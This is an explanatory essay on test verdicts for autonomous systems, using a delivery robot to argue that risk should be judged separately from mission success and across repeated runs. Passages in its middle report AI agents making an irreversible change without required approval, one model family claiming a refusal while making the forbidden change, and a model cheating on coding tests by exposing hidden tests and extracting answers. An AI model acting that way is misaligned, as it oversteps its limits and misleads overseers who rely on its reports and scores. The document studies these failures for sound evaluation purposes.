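# Test verdicts for safety-critical autonomous systems: judging risk separately from mission success, and how many runs a pass requires

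## What a test verdict is and why autonomous systems strain it

To test a machine or a program, engineers put it into a chosen situation and compare what it does with what it should do. The test verdict is the result of that comparison, usually "pass" or "fail". Much of the vocabulary comes from telecommunications, where a specification can list in advance which messages a device may send and when. This practice suits self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots less well.

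*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that decides for itself how to achieve the goals people give it. The paper acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition, but finds some consensus on three features: independent decisions, little human intervention, and surroundings that are complex and hard to predict. Autonomy does not require intelligence, and even a clever robot in an assembly plant counts as automated rather than autonomous on this view, because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do.

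The example here is an imaginary but ordinary delivery robot, a six-wheeled box of about 40 kilograms that carries a parcel along the pavement at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Its mission is to reach a customer's door within ten minutes. The route is 600 metres long, runs past pedestrians and crosses one road. At full speed the drive would take just under seven minutes, leaving a little over three minutes for waiting, slowing down and going round people. Nobody scripts where the robot should stop or for whom.

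### Test case, run, oracle and verdict

A test case specifies a situation, a task and the rules for judging the outcome. For example, the robot might start at the depot gate in daylight on dry pavement, and a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van just before the crossing. The robot must get the parcel to the door within ten minutes, touch nobody, and keep at least half a metre from the pedestrian whenever it is moving.

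ETSI's *Vocabulary of terms used in communication protocols conformance testing* (1993), a glossary from the European telecommunications standards institute, requires such a description to be complete enough for a tester to assign a verdict unambiguously to every possible outcome. The description must also begin and end in a stable state, so that the test case can run in isolation from the others. Meeting these requirements is laborious but feasible for a communication protocol. It is harder for a robot on a pavement, because the possible outcomes, such as arriving on time at the neighbour's door or having a child sit on it, have no obvious limit.

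A run, or test execution, is one performance of a test case, in a simulator or on a real street. It produces an outcome, which ETSI's *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality* defines as the sequence of events and the associated data. The oracle is the procedure that assigns a verdict to that outcome. It can be a program that reads distances from a log or a person who watches the video. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) points out that developers rely heavily on experts to assess test outcomes, and that the experts' judgement depends on their experience and can be subjective.

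A program can serve as the oracle only if somebody first specifies correct behaviour, which is difficult. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system which sees a pedestrian should stop at least ten feet away. Even this short rule involves perceiving the pedestrian in sensor signals, deciding how to respond and carrying out the decision, and engineers describe each of these in different terms. We also expect anyone who shares a pavement with us to behave "reasonably", which people recognise easily but find very hard to turn into requirements.

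A run verdict is the judgement on one run, while a campaign verdict is the judgement on the robot, drawn from many runs. The difference matters a great deal for the delivery robot, though it hardly matters for much conventional software.

### The verdicts that conformance testing already uses

Conformance testing checks whether an implementation behaves as its specification requires. Bertrand, Jéron and colleagues (2012), in *Off-line Test Selection with Test Purposes for Non-deterministic Timed Automata*, describe the usual setting, in which the implementation is a black box and the tester interacts with it only through its interface. This setting also suits robots. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, count black-box components among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems, along with the unpredictable physical environment.

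The test language TTCN-3, which ETSI standardises, has five verdicts in the 2021 edition used here. The Object Management Group, which maintains the modelling language UML, predefines the same five in its testing profile, according to *UTP2 2.0 FTF*.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The behaviour agrees with the specification and the test achieved its purpose | The pedestrian steps out, the robot keeps its distance and the parcel arrives after eight minutes |
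| fail | The specification does not allow the behaviour | The robot runs over the pedestrian's foot |
| inconclusive | No failure occurred, but the test did not achieve its purpose | The actor playing the pedestrian misses the cue and the robot drives along an empty pavement |
| none | No verdict yet; every test component starts with this value | The robot is still at the depot gate |
| error | Something went wrong in the test system | The simulator crashes halfway along the route |

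The wording for pass, fail and inconclusive follows Hierons's *Verdict Functions in Testing with a Fault Domain or Test Hypotheses*. His example of an inconclusive run is a test that must open a connection over an unreliable medium before trying some operation. If the connection never opens, the device has done nothing wrong, but the tester has learned nothing about the operation. An error makes the run invalid, so it gives no information about the robot at all. In TTCN-3, only the test system can set this verdict, not the author of a test case.

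In ETSI's vocabulary, a test fails if the outcome violates the requirement that the test case targets or includes another event that the specifications rule out. A punctuality test can therefore fail because of a collision, provided that the specifications prohibit collisions.

TTCN-3 also defines how verdicts combine. Several test components may watch one run, each with its own verdict. For example, one may measure the distance to pedestrians while another keeps the time. When they finish, the test system gives the run the highest-ranked of their verdicts, in the order fail, inconclusive, pass, none. If the distance component ends on fail and the clock component on pass, the run fails even though it was on time.

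The error verdict outranks all of these. ETSI lets the tester set a supervision timer for the whole test case, and a run that exceeds it ends in error, whatever happened before. If the robot hits somebody and then stays still until the timer expires, the verdict is "error", and a tester who discards such runs as invalid will discard the record of a collision. The supervision timer also cannot serve as the ten-minute delivery limit, because a late delivery would then count as a fault in the test equipment. The delivery limit needs its own timer that leads to a fail, with the supervision timer set well beyond it to catch a frozen simulator.

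### Why the same test case can end differently

A deterministic program that computes the price of a delivery from the parcel's weight and the distance always gives the same output for the same input. A tester therefore needs to run each input only once, until somebody changes the code. The difficulty is the number of inputs to test.

Conformance testing has ways to handle non-determinism. A specification may permit the robot either to wait for a pedestrian or to go round, and the correct next actions depend on which it did. To give a correct verdict, the tester has to foresee which actions are permitted after every observation. Bertrand and colleagues show that this is hard for timed models, because there is in general no exact way to work out all the permitted actions beforehand. The theory covers which behaviours are allowed, but not how often the robot will show each one, which is usually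 the more important question for safety.

Repeating a simulated test with the same input often gives different behaviour, although a fixed random seed and a deterministic physics engine should prevent this. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains why, using a mobile robot built on the Leo Rover platform. Variation can come from the physics engine, floating-point arithmetic, the order in which the computer handles events, image capture and processing, the fluctuating running time of the neural network that controls the robot, and message delays between its software components. Identical inputs can then produce different traces and, sometimes, a failure in one run but not in the next.

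A small delay can change a test verdict. Suppose the delivery robot revises its plan ten times a second, and one camera image arrives just too late for the next revision. The robot brakes a tenth of a second later, so at 1.5 metres per second it travels another 15 centimetres first. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers another 14 centimetres in that time. The gap between them shrinks to 31 centimetres instead of 60, which breaks the half-metre rule and changes the verdict from pass to fail, even though the software and the test case are the same.

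Learned components tend to amplify such differences. A trained network is usually a fixed function, so identical pixels should give the same output, apart from rounding, but on a street the pixels are never identical. Sensor noise, a low sun or a slightly different viewing angle can push a detection score from just above the threshold to just below it, and the robot then treats a person as background for a few frames. A pedestrian who hesitates, looks at a phone or politely steps aside also changes what the robot sees next, and the robot's reaction changes what the pedestrian does, so two runs that began alike soon have little in common.

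Testers call a test flaky when repeated runs of it sometimes pass and sometimes fail. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes such inconsistency both within one simulator and between different ones. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports that 1% to 5% of test cases are flaky, depending on how one defines a failing test. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises results from Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the scenarios they ran in the driving simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. These figures come from different simulators and use different definitions, so neither is a general rate. They also measure how many test cases can give inconsistent results, not how often a given test case goes wrong.

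What a tester should do about variation depends on its source. Osikowicz and colleagues blame unintended non-determinism in the simulator, including bugs and the rendering engine, and *SensoDat* (2024) warns that a flaky test need not reveal a bug in the system, since the test code alone may cause the flakiness. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), by contrast, many failures would not reproduce, and one of the main reasons was that the driving software, Baidu's Apollo, is not deterministic. The simulator also grew slower and less responsive over a long series of tests. The tester should remove variation that comes from the equipment, but variation from the robot and the people around it belongs in the result because it will also occur in real use. Discarding flaky tests, a common remedy, removes both kinds. A test case in which the robot clips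 a pedestrian in one run out of fifty would be discarded as flaky, even though it is probably the most informative one in the collection.

A hundred runs of a test can all use the same situation or can cover many variations of it. Engineers who test automated vehicles describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as a robot crossing a road when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. A logical scenario turns this description into parameters with ranges, such as a pedestrian who walks at 0.5 to 2 metres per second and appears 1 to 10 metres ahead. A concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter, and only a concrete scenario can be simulated. Repeated runs of one concrete scenario differ because of factors such as noise and timing. Runs of many concrete scenarios from the same logical scenario also differ because some of the situations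 are harder than others.

Hierons argues that a verdict should sometimes rest on a set of runs, because the set can support conclusions that no single run does. Suppose a tester assumes that a robot's software is deterministic, but in two runs under identical conditions the robot drives around a bollard on the left the first time and on the right the second. Each run is a pass on its own, but together they refute the assumption. Hierons uses logical deduction, mainly about deterministic systems, rather than frequencies, but the verdict on a robot that varies from run to run must also rest on a set of runs.

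### Hazard, harm and risk

The test runs are meant to assess risk, which safety engineers describe using several related terms. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, and in most standards also damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The delivery robot standing still in the middle of the road is a hazard even when no car is coming. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Exposure is how often, or for how long, people are in a situation where the hazard could hurt them. Crossing a quiet lane at noon creates less exposure than crossing outside a school at the end of lessons. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A bumped shin may be fairly likely, but the harm is mild. A cyclist is unlikely to swerve around the stranded robot into traffic, but could die doing so.

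Autonomous systems can pose hazards other than collisions. Farrell and colleagues list the main hazards for eleven such systems, including fire or explosion for a drone that inspects mines and misdiagnosis for a system that helps hospital staff sort emergency patients.

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. This definition allows some risk, which a robot that moves among people will always carry, but it requires somebody to decide how much is acceptable. Testing cannot set that limit and can only help to show whether the robot is within it.

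### Accepting a system on incomplete evidence

Safety requirements at this level are often frequencies, such as Leahy and colleagues' example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. No single run can satisfy or violate such a requirement, and even a hundred runs can't settle it with certainty, so the campaign verdict is statistical and may be wrong.

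Statisticians begin with a null hypothesis, an assumption they keep until the data provide strong enough evidence against it. In a safety test, the cautious null hypothesis is that the robot is too dangerous. More exactly, it is that the probability of an unacceptable-risk event is at or above the tolerable limit, the highest probability that the people responsible are willing to accept. An unacceptable-risk event is a run in which the robot exposes someone or something to more risk than a stated limit, whether or not harm follows. The tester accepts the robot only if the test results would be very surprising were the null hypothesis true. A robot that isn't accepted has not been proved dangerous, because there may have been too few runs.

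A test verdict can be wrong in two ways. False acceptance means accepting a robot whose true event probability is at or above the tolerable limit. False rejection means failing to accept one that is good enough. Pedestrians bear most of the harm from a false acceptance. A false rejection first harms the manufacturer, though it may also harm the public if the robot would have replaced more dangerous delivery vans.

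Short test campaigns make false acceptance easy. A robot that clips someone on one crossing in a hundred will complete twenty test crossings without touching anyone about four times out of five. A stricter acceptance rule reduces this risk, but if the number of runs is fixed, it also rejects more robots that are good enough.

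## Why a completed mission can still be a failed test

A robot can make many dangerous road crossings without a collision. Suppose a low sun sometimes blinds a delivery robot's camera, and the robot then drives onto the road without detecting the traffic. If a car is close, they may collide. If the road happens to be empty, the same behaviour ends with the parcel delivered on time, and a tester who looks only at the result will record a pass.

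### Harm depends partly on luck

Linz (2020), in a book chapter on testing autonomous systems, takes an example from Ertle's dissertation in which a service robot delivers the dishes as instructed but may set a plastic one on a hot hob. The robot has then completed its mission, and nothing about it is broken in the usual sense. Whether the plastic melts or the kitchen burns depends on things outside the robot, such as whether someone has just been cooking and whether anyone notices the smell in time. If the robot cannot tell a hob from a worktop, it will do the same when the hob is cold.

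The robot has some control over the hazards it creates, but often none over who or what is nearby. The same behaviour will therefore cause harm on some days and not on others, so a run without harm does not show that the behaviour was safe. Because the test is meant to find out what the robot will do to people in future, the tester has to judge the behaviour as well as its result.

Even when the road is empty, it matters whether the robot looked before driving. A robot that looks, sees no cars and drives would have waited for a car, unlike one that drives without looking. The two can look the same in a video taken from across the street, so to tell them apart, the tester needs a record of what the robot had detected, or another run with a car in it.

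Suppose, for example, that the robot crosses blind in one run out of ten, and that a car is close enough to hit it one time in twenty. If the two are independent, a collision occurs in one run out of 200. A tester who waits for a collision then has about a 61% chance of seeing none in a hundred runs and missing the problem. For a tester who can recognise blind crossings, the chance of missing it is only about 1 in 38,000.

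Bad luck can also make a safe robot look unsafe. For example, a cyclist reading a message may be injured by riding into a robot that is standing still beside a wall. The tester should investigate, in case the robot was harder to see than expected, but the injury alone does not show that the robot took an unacceptable risk.

Regulation also covers harm that could happen but hasn't. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes residual risk as the potential for harm that remains after engineers have taken appropriate precautions. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

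A second kind of luck arises because the system itself may behave differently from run to run. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured this for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves) working on a simulated company's database. Each run started with a fresh copy of the database, and a program then compared the final state with the initial one and recorded any damage. Across 2,128 runs of nine models, no combination of model and task caused damage every time. In the development set, 13 combinations caused damage at least once, and a single run of one of these would miss the damage 80% of the time on average. For a second set of models the figure was 57.5%, but it came from only five such combinations, which Khurdi reports as too few to confirm the result.

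In one of these tasks, the agent had to get a board's approval before making an irreversible change, and the correct behaviour was to stop and wait. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. The tester has to repeat the test, because the agent behaved well in the other 27 runs and judging risk instead of harm would not have revealed the problem in any of them.

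### Four combinations of mission and risk

If a tester records the mission and the risk separately, a run can end in four ways.

| Mission | Risk | Delivery robot | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| achieved | acceptable | It waits for a gap in the traffic and delivers the parcel on time | It puts the dishes on the worktop |
| achieved | unacceptable | It drives out in front of a cyclist, who swerves, and delivers the parcel on time | It puts a plastic bowl on the hot hob |
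| not achieved | acceptable | Its camera is dirty, so it stops at the edge of a wide pavement and calls an operator | It cannot find a free surface, so it keeps hold of the bowl and asks for help |
| not achieved | unacceptable | It stops in the middle of the road and stays there | It drops a glass where a child is playing |

Pass and fail can divide this table in two obvious ways, and both lose important information. Imagine that two delivery robots each make 100 runs. Robot A safely delivers 90 parcels, and on the other ten runs it stops safely and calls for help. Robot B delivers all 100 parcels, but on ten runs it drives out in front of a cyclist. If a pass means arrival, A scores 90 and B scores 100. If a pass also requires acceptable risk, both score 90. A buyer could not learn from either score that robot A may need little more than a way to clean its camera, while robot B should not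 be on the street.

According to Khurdi, benchmarks for AI agents have the same problem. ReliabilityBench checks whether the agent reached the intended final state, such as a confirmed reservation for the right passenger. It does not score changes the agent made elsewhere. EnterpriseOps-Gym does check for unintended side effects, but it combines them with everything else into one all-or-nothing result.

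A single fail label can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot is unsure whether the road is clear. If it stops, the run fails. If it drives on, it has a 60% chance of passing and otherwise gets the same fail, even though driving on endangers people on the crossing and stopping does not. A team that tunes its software to pass more runs will therefore tend to produce a robot that drives on.

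A run can still be unsafe after the system abandons its task. Farrell and colleagues call a system passively safe if it remains safe when it takes no action. The delivery robot is passively safe on most of the pavement, but not once it enters the road. A drone in the air is not passively safe. In one of their case studies, a drone that inspects mines has to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. When it does so, it gives up the inspection but does what its engineers wanted in the circumstances.

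The mission result still matters, because a robot can avoid accidents on the road by never leaving the depot. Farrell and colleagues warn that badly chosen restrictions can produce a system that is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. In formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a system, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. Road tests need a similar distinction. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports excessive caution separately from safety failures for eight automated driving programs.

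### Who uses such a verdict

An explicit test verdict called "unacceptable risk" is hard to find. Farrell and colleagues write that the mine drone should not introduce "unacceptable risks" of its own, but this is a design aim, and they propose no verdict of that name. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes a method for testing autonomous trains, cars and aircraft, but mentions only pass and fail verdicts.

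Other researchers have drawn similar distinctions under different names. Khurdi distinguishes FAIL_SAFE, where the agent only fails at its task, from FAIL_DAMAGE, which requires actual damage. A plastic bowl on a hot hob would not count as FAIL_DAMAGE if somebody switched the hob off in time. *AgentS4D* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents, judges completion and safety separately, so a run can be both complete and unsafe. For simulated driving, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) separates safe caution and safe progress from accidents and other unsafe outcomes.

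Engineers also judge risk separately from mission success without giving the result a special name. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse competition in which robots pick and assemble parts. One research team added a monitor that checked only whether a robot on an overhead gantry kept its distance from a human operator. The robots competed as before. Judging the two separately is therefore practical, at least where a simulator supplies exact positions, and a verdict based on risk would mostly extend what testers already do.

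### One model with three scores

A recent AI evaluation shows how much a result can change depending on whether testers count a hard-to-classify kind of run as a success or a failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than a hundred software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up (METR, 2026).

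METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

Normally METR counts such runs as failures, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results of all three possible treatments:

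| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| count as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| discard | about 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours, beyond the range where the test is reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and the recorded runs are the same. METR commented that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". Discarding the runs was not neutral, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

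The comparison with the hot hob has limits. The household robot did deliver the dishes, whereas a model that steals the answer has usually not solved the task. Cheating on a coding test also need not endanger anyone. Counting cheating runs separately would not show what the model could have done honestly, but it would distinguish how much the model can do from how often it breaks the rules. Readers could then see how much of the estimate depends on how those runs are treated.

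### Objections

An engineer may object that the hot hob only reveals a gap in the requirements. If someone had written that the robot must not put plastic on a hot surface, the run would have been an ordinary fail. This is a good objection where engineers can write down everything that matters. In such cases, Eder and colleagues call a test suite complete if, under stated assumptions, every correct implementation passes all the tests and every faulty one fails at least one. In their example, an autonomous freight train's controller has a module that decides whether to brake, coast or accelerate. They sort the module's possible inputs into 28 classes and need about 600 test cases.

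However, they do not recommend complete test suites for whole systems, and they concede that many autonomous systems are too complex to model comprehensively. Engineers instead describe such systems with a library of scenarios, and then have to ask whether the library is complete. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, who studied the testing of autonomous decisions for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describe an explosion in the number of combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions.

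Even in a kitchen, 200 objects and 50 places to put them make 10,000 combinations, without counting conditions such as whether the hob is on or a child is within reach. Instead of listing the unsafe combinations, the engineer can write a general rule, such as "do not put anything where it is likely to cause serious harm". But to apply that rule, the tester has to judge how likely and how serious the harm would be, which is a risk judgement even if it is labelled a requirement in the test report.

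Even with complete requirements, a fail could indicate very different levels of risk. A train that stays put when it should accelerate and a train that accelerates towards an obstacle both violate the specification, but only the second is likely to kill someone. Farrell and colleagues similarly note that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. A pass can be just as ambiguous. Eder's train must stop for an obstacle and wait until somebody removes it, so a train that waits for hours behind a fallen tree behaves correctly even though its freight arrives late.

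Somebody must eventually make a yes-or-no decision about releasing the robot, but that doesn't mean every run needs the same two labels. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a process that ends in one pass or fail for the vehicle. The tester first checks prescriptive rules, and a failure there ends the evaluation. Otherwise, the tester assesses the likelihood and severity of possible harm and compares them with what is tolerable.

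The two kinds of failure also need different limits. A delivery company might accept one late parcel in twenty, but only one dangerous crossing in 100,000. If it counted both together, the first limit would allow 5,000 times too many dangerous crossings, and the second would reject almost any robot that sometimes stops for roadworks. Separate records also allow a more useful answer than yes or no. If all the unacceptable runs happened on the road, the company could release the robot for routes that stay on the pavement. When there are too few runs to decide, a tester can report a third, inconclusive result, as *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes.

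The objection that more verdicts invite dispute and gaming is harder to answer. A manufacturer whose robot brushed past a pram has an incentive to call the risk acceptable and, if that fails, to call the run inconclusive or blame the simulator.

Testers can make this harder by fixing the rules before the first run. *AgentS4D* defines in advance what evidence would make a run unsafe. A run without such evidence counts as safe only if the records are good enough to support that verdict, and is otherwise inconclusive. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, verified harm takes priority over anything that happens afterwards, even if the agent completes the task or repairs the damage. An execution error does not override the harm either, as it would in TTCN-3, so a manufacturer could not use a simulator crash to discard a recorded collision.

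The evidence should also come from outside the system under test. In Khurdi's study, one family of models made the forbidden change while saying it had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. Comparing the database states revealed the damage. A delivery robot's log can also be wrong, because it will not include a pedestrian the robot never detected. An independent camera helps, but Farrell and colleagues caution that complete information about what happened may be unavailable outside the laboratory.

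Two assessors can watch the same robot pass the same pram and still disagree about whether it left enough room. They would have the same disagreement if the only verdicts were pass and fail, just as METR's estimate depended on how to classify cheating. But each additional verdict creates another boundary to dispute, which is a good reason to add as few as possible.

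## Choosing the set of verdicts

Test engineers have already subdivided pass and fail in several ways. Some grade how well a vehicle performed, some distinguish driving on from holding back, and some record whether anyone had expected the behaviour. The delivery robot needs only some of these distinctions.

### Grades of passing and kinds of failing

*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes a procedure for approving self-driving vehicles for road testing. The applicant, for example the manufacturer, runs the tests and reports the results. An independent assessor physically repeats some of the tests and advises the authority that decides on approval. Because manufacturers want to keep detailed results confidential, they report only a grade for each test: fail, acceptable, fair or good.

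"Acceptable" is a pass, but the vehicle automatically receives a non-conformity, which is a formal request that the applicant consider improvements. The assessor can also add an observation, for instance that the vehicle behaved erratically without endangering anyone. The vehicle starts with, say, 100 points and loses one to three for each non-conformity. If it loses all its points, it fails the assessment even if it passed every test. In a hypothetical example with 14 tests, the vehicle passes 12, fails two and receives four non-conformities.

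These grades give early warning of a vehicle that only just passes. However, a non-conformity can mean either that the vehicle did poorly or that the assessor obtained a worse result than the applicant reported. When a system's performance varies from run to run, the worse result may be due to chance. If the delivery robot earns "good" in four out of five runs and "fair" in the rest, an applicant who honestly reports "good" after one run has a 20% chance of a non-conformity when the assessor repeats the test once.

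Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021) also use non-conformities in *ViSTA*. They designed 50 simulator test cases for Baidu's driving software, Apollo. A collision is an immediate failure, which fails the test case. Unnecessary braking is a non-conformity, which turns a pass into a pass with conditions. This keeps small faults such as unnecessary braking from failing a test case, but "fail" still covers very different behaviour. In one test, the car would not move at a yellow light, which the simulator left on for an unrealistically long time. In another, it passed dangerously close to a pedestrian while overtaking. *ViSTA* records both as "Fail", and missing the time limit alone can also cause a fail.

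Their grades also overlap. Following a cyclist too closely is a non-conformity, but driving too close to the pedestrian led to a fail. If the car follows a cyclist too closely and then passes too close, a tester could give either grade for much the same danger. The delivery robot's verdicts should therefore depend on questions that each have only one answer.

### Going ahead and holding back

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, judge what a car does separately from whether it does it safely. They tested four open-source autopilots, Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL, in simulated merges, lane changes and crossings with yield signs or traffic lights. In each situation, the car has to go ahead or hold back, so the main verdicts are safe progress, unsafe progress, safe caution and unsafe caution. Stopping in the middle of a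 junction to let someone pass is unsafe caution. Accidents, software failures and blocking another vehicle's path have their own verdicts.

Li and colleagues found defects in 3,962 of 14,506 test cases, or 27%. They deliberately concentrated on cases where going ahead is only just possible, so this rate does not apply to ordinary driving. They also switched off the sources of random variation they knew of, so the figures count the situations in which a defect appeared but do not show how often the same situation would end badly if repeated.

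Counting only defects would give Autoware a perfect record for lane changes, even though it never changed lanes. It held back safely in all 381 cases. Carla changed lanes safely in 611 of 1,191 cases, held back safely in 371 and had an accident in 209.

Safe caution still covers both a car that waits because it has to and one that waits because it is too timid. Li and colleagues tell these apart by comparing test cases, for instance when an autopilot uses a small gap but refuses a larger one. For the delivery robot, the ten-minute limit largely separates the two, because a robot that hesitates for too long fails its mission.

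### Expected and unexpected behaviour

A tester can also record whether anyone had foreseen what the system did. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe how their earlier method, UncerTest, does this in *Uncertainty-Aware Test Prioritization*. Engineers first model what a system might do and why. A home alarm, for example, might not react to an intruder because somebody has jammed its motion sensor. After a run, the tester notes whether the foreseen behaviour occurred and whether its foreseen cause was present, absent or unspecified. These combinations give six verdicts. A seventh covers behaviour that is not in the model.

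None of the seven indicates whether the behaviour was dangerous, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to practitioners to decide whether a surprise is a defect. If the delivery robot backs into a hedge to let a pram pass, the tester should write that down, because nobody knows what the robot will do next time. A note beside the verdict is enough, since splitting every verdict into expected and unexpected versions would double the list.

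### Six verdicts for the delivery robot

The set below keeps the two judgements on risk and mission, and adds two verdicts for runs that cannot support them.

| Verdict | Condition | What the tester does next |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The planned situation arose, the risk stayed acceptable and the parcel arrived on time | Count the run and keep the recording for comparison with later software |
| mission failed, acceptable risk | The robot did not deliver on time but exposed nobody to unacceptable risk | Pass the log to the engineers and continue testing |
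| unacceptable risk, mission achieved | The robot exposed someone or something to unacceptable risk and delivered on time | Stop this test case until the safety engineers know the cause |
| unacceptable risk, mission failed | The robot exposed someone or something to unacceptable risk and did not deliver on time | Do the same, and check whether giving up the mission caused the danger |
| inconclusive | The test equipment worked, but the planned situation did not arise, for a reason other than the robot giving up | Repeat the run, and revise the test case if this keeps happening |
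| invalid | The test equipment, simulator or oracle failed and left the risk or the mission result unknown | Repair the fault, then repeat the run |

Several conditions can hold at once, so the tester asks four questions in order and stops at the first that gives a verdict.

1. Do reliable records show that the robot exposed someone or something to unacceptable risk? If so, the verdict is one of the two for unacceptable risk, depending on the mission.
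2. Did the test equipment, simulator or oracle fail and leave the risk or the mission result unknown? If so, the run is invalid.
3. Did the planned situation fail to arise, for a reason other than the robot giving up? If so, the run is inconclusive.
4. Did the parcel arrive within ten minutes? If so, the run is a pass, and otherwise the mission failed with acceptable risk.

Unacceptable risk takes priority over other verdicts because nothing that happens later can undo it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* gives the same priority to broken prescriptive rules. If the simulator crashes after a collision, the tester records unacceptable risk and a failed mission, and notes the crash so that the run can be excluded from the punctuality figures. This requires reliable records of the collision, since a simulated pedestrian who suddenly appears inside the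 robot is a fault in the simulator.

The second question comes before the fourth because a simulator crash would otherwise be mistaken for a late delivery. Without the exception in the third question, a robot that always stopped short of the road would get inconclusive verdicts, even though it would also fail to cross when delivering to customers.

### Telling invalid from inconclusive

Some invalid runs are obvious. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), which describes automated tests of drone software, one connection timed out before the test produced a readable log. Other equipment faults leave a complete and plausible record. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that judge which of two videos is physically possible. The scoring program mistakenly included padding zeros in its averages. Correcting this raised the share of right answers only from 48.3%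 to 48.5%, but it changed the labels of 11 of the 506 tests. Eight of these switched between right under every setting and wrong under every setting.

Two results from Piazzoni and colleagues also look invalid by the second question. In one test, Apollo drove through a construction site because the simulator had not sent it data about the traffic cones, and this counted as a fail. In the other, which counted as a pass, the simulator gave Apollo the position of a pedestrian who was supposed to be hidden behind a parked truck.

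A run is still valid if the robot's own software crashes. Li and colleagues recorded 667 software failures in Apollo's 2,688 lane-change cases. Discarding those cases would have removed a quarter of the total and three quarters of the defects.

A run can be inconclusive even when nothing is faulty. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of a car that reaches a green light and can drive through without changing its speed. The car succeeds, but nobody can tell whether it drove well or would have ignored a red light too. Similarly, the delivery robot may reach the crossing after the pedestrian has gone.

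*AgentAssay* uses "inconclusive" for a whole set of runs rather than a single run. If 45 out of 50 runs pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate extends from about 79% to 96%. That is too few runs to show whether the system meets a requirement of 85%, even though every run may have had a clear verdict. "Undecided" is a better term for such a campaign because it needs more runs, whereas an inconclusive run needs the pedestrian's timing corrected.

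### How many grades, and whether harm is one of them

Three grades of risk and three of mission success would make nine combinations, and adding inconclusive and invalid would bring the total to eleven verdicts. The tester can get the same detail by saving the measurements, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian and the delivery time. If a run stayed within the limit by two centimetres, the tester should add an observation of the kind de Gelder and Op den Camp use. The tester should also record the severity of the possible harm, because the later statistical criterion sets different limits for different severities.

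Actual harm should be recorded as a fact beside the verdict and should always lead to an investigation. There is a reasonable case for giving it its own verdict, since a collision is easier to prove than a near miss and an injured person needs help whatever the tester thinks of the robot, but harm is a poor guide to how the robot behaved. At yield signs, Apollo had no accidents in 903 cases, yet it broke a safety rule in 500 of them, for example by being in the junction at the same time as another vehicle. Conversely, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites a manual analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents generated by the test tool AV-Fuzzer to other road users.

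Simple rules for assigning blame do not help much. Li and colleagues' oracle assigns fault to the vehicle whose front hits the other, so if the delivery robot rolled out a metre in front of a car and the car hit it, the driver would be to blame. In the merging tests, the other vehicle ran into the autopilot's car in 593 of 781 accidents. Li and colleagues still count all 781 as defects, which seems right, since a car that pulls out into too small a gap is likely to be hit.

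### Who may overrule the oracle

In Piazzoni and colleagues' tests, at least three experts review the measurements and make the final judgement. They can settle disagreements by consensus or a vote. Expert review catches problems that a program misses, but it also lets reviewers explain away a bad result. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that different risk outcomes may need different levels of sign-off.

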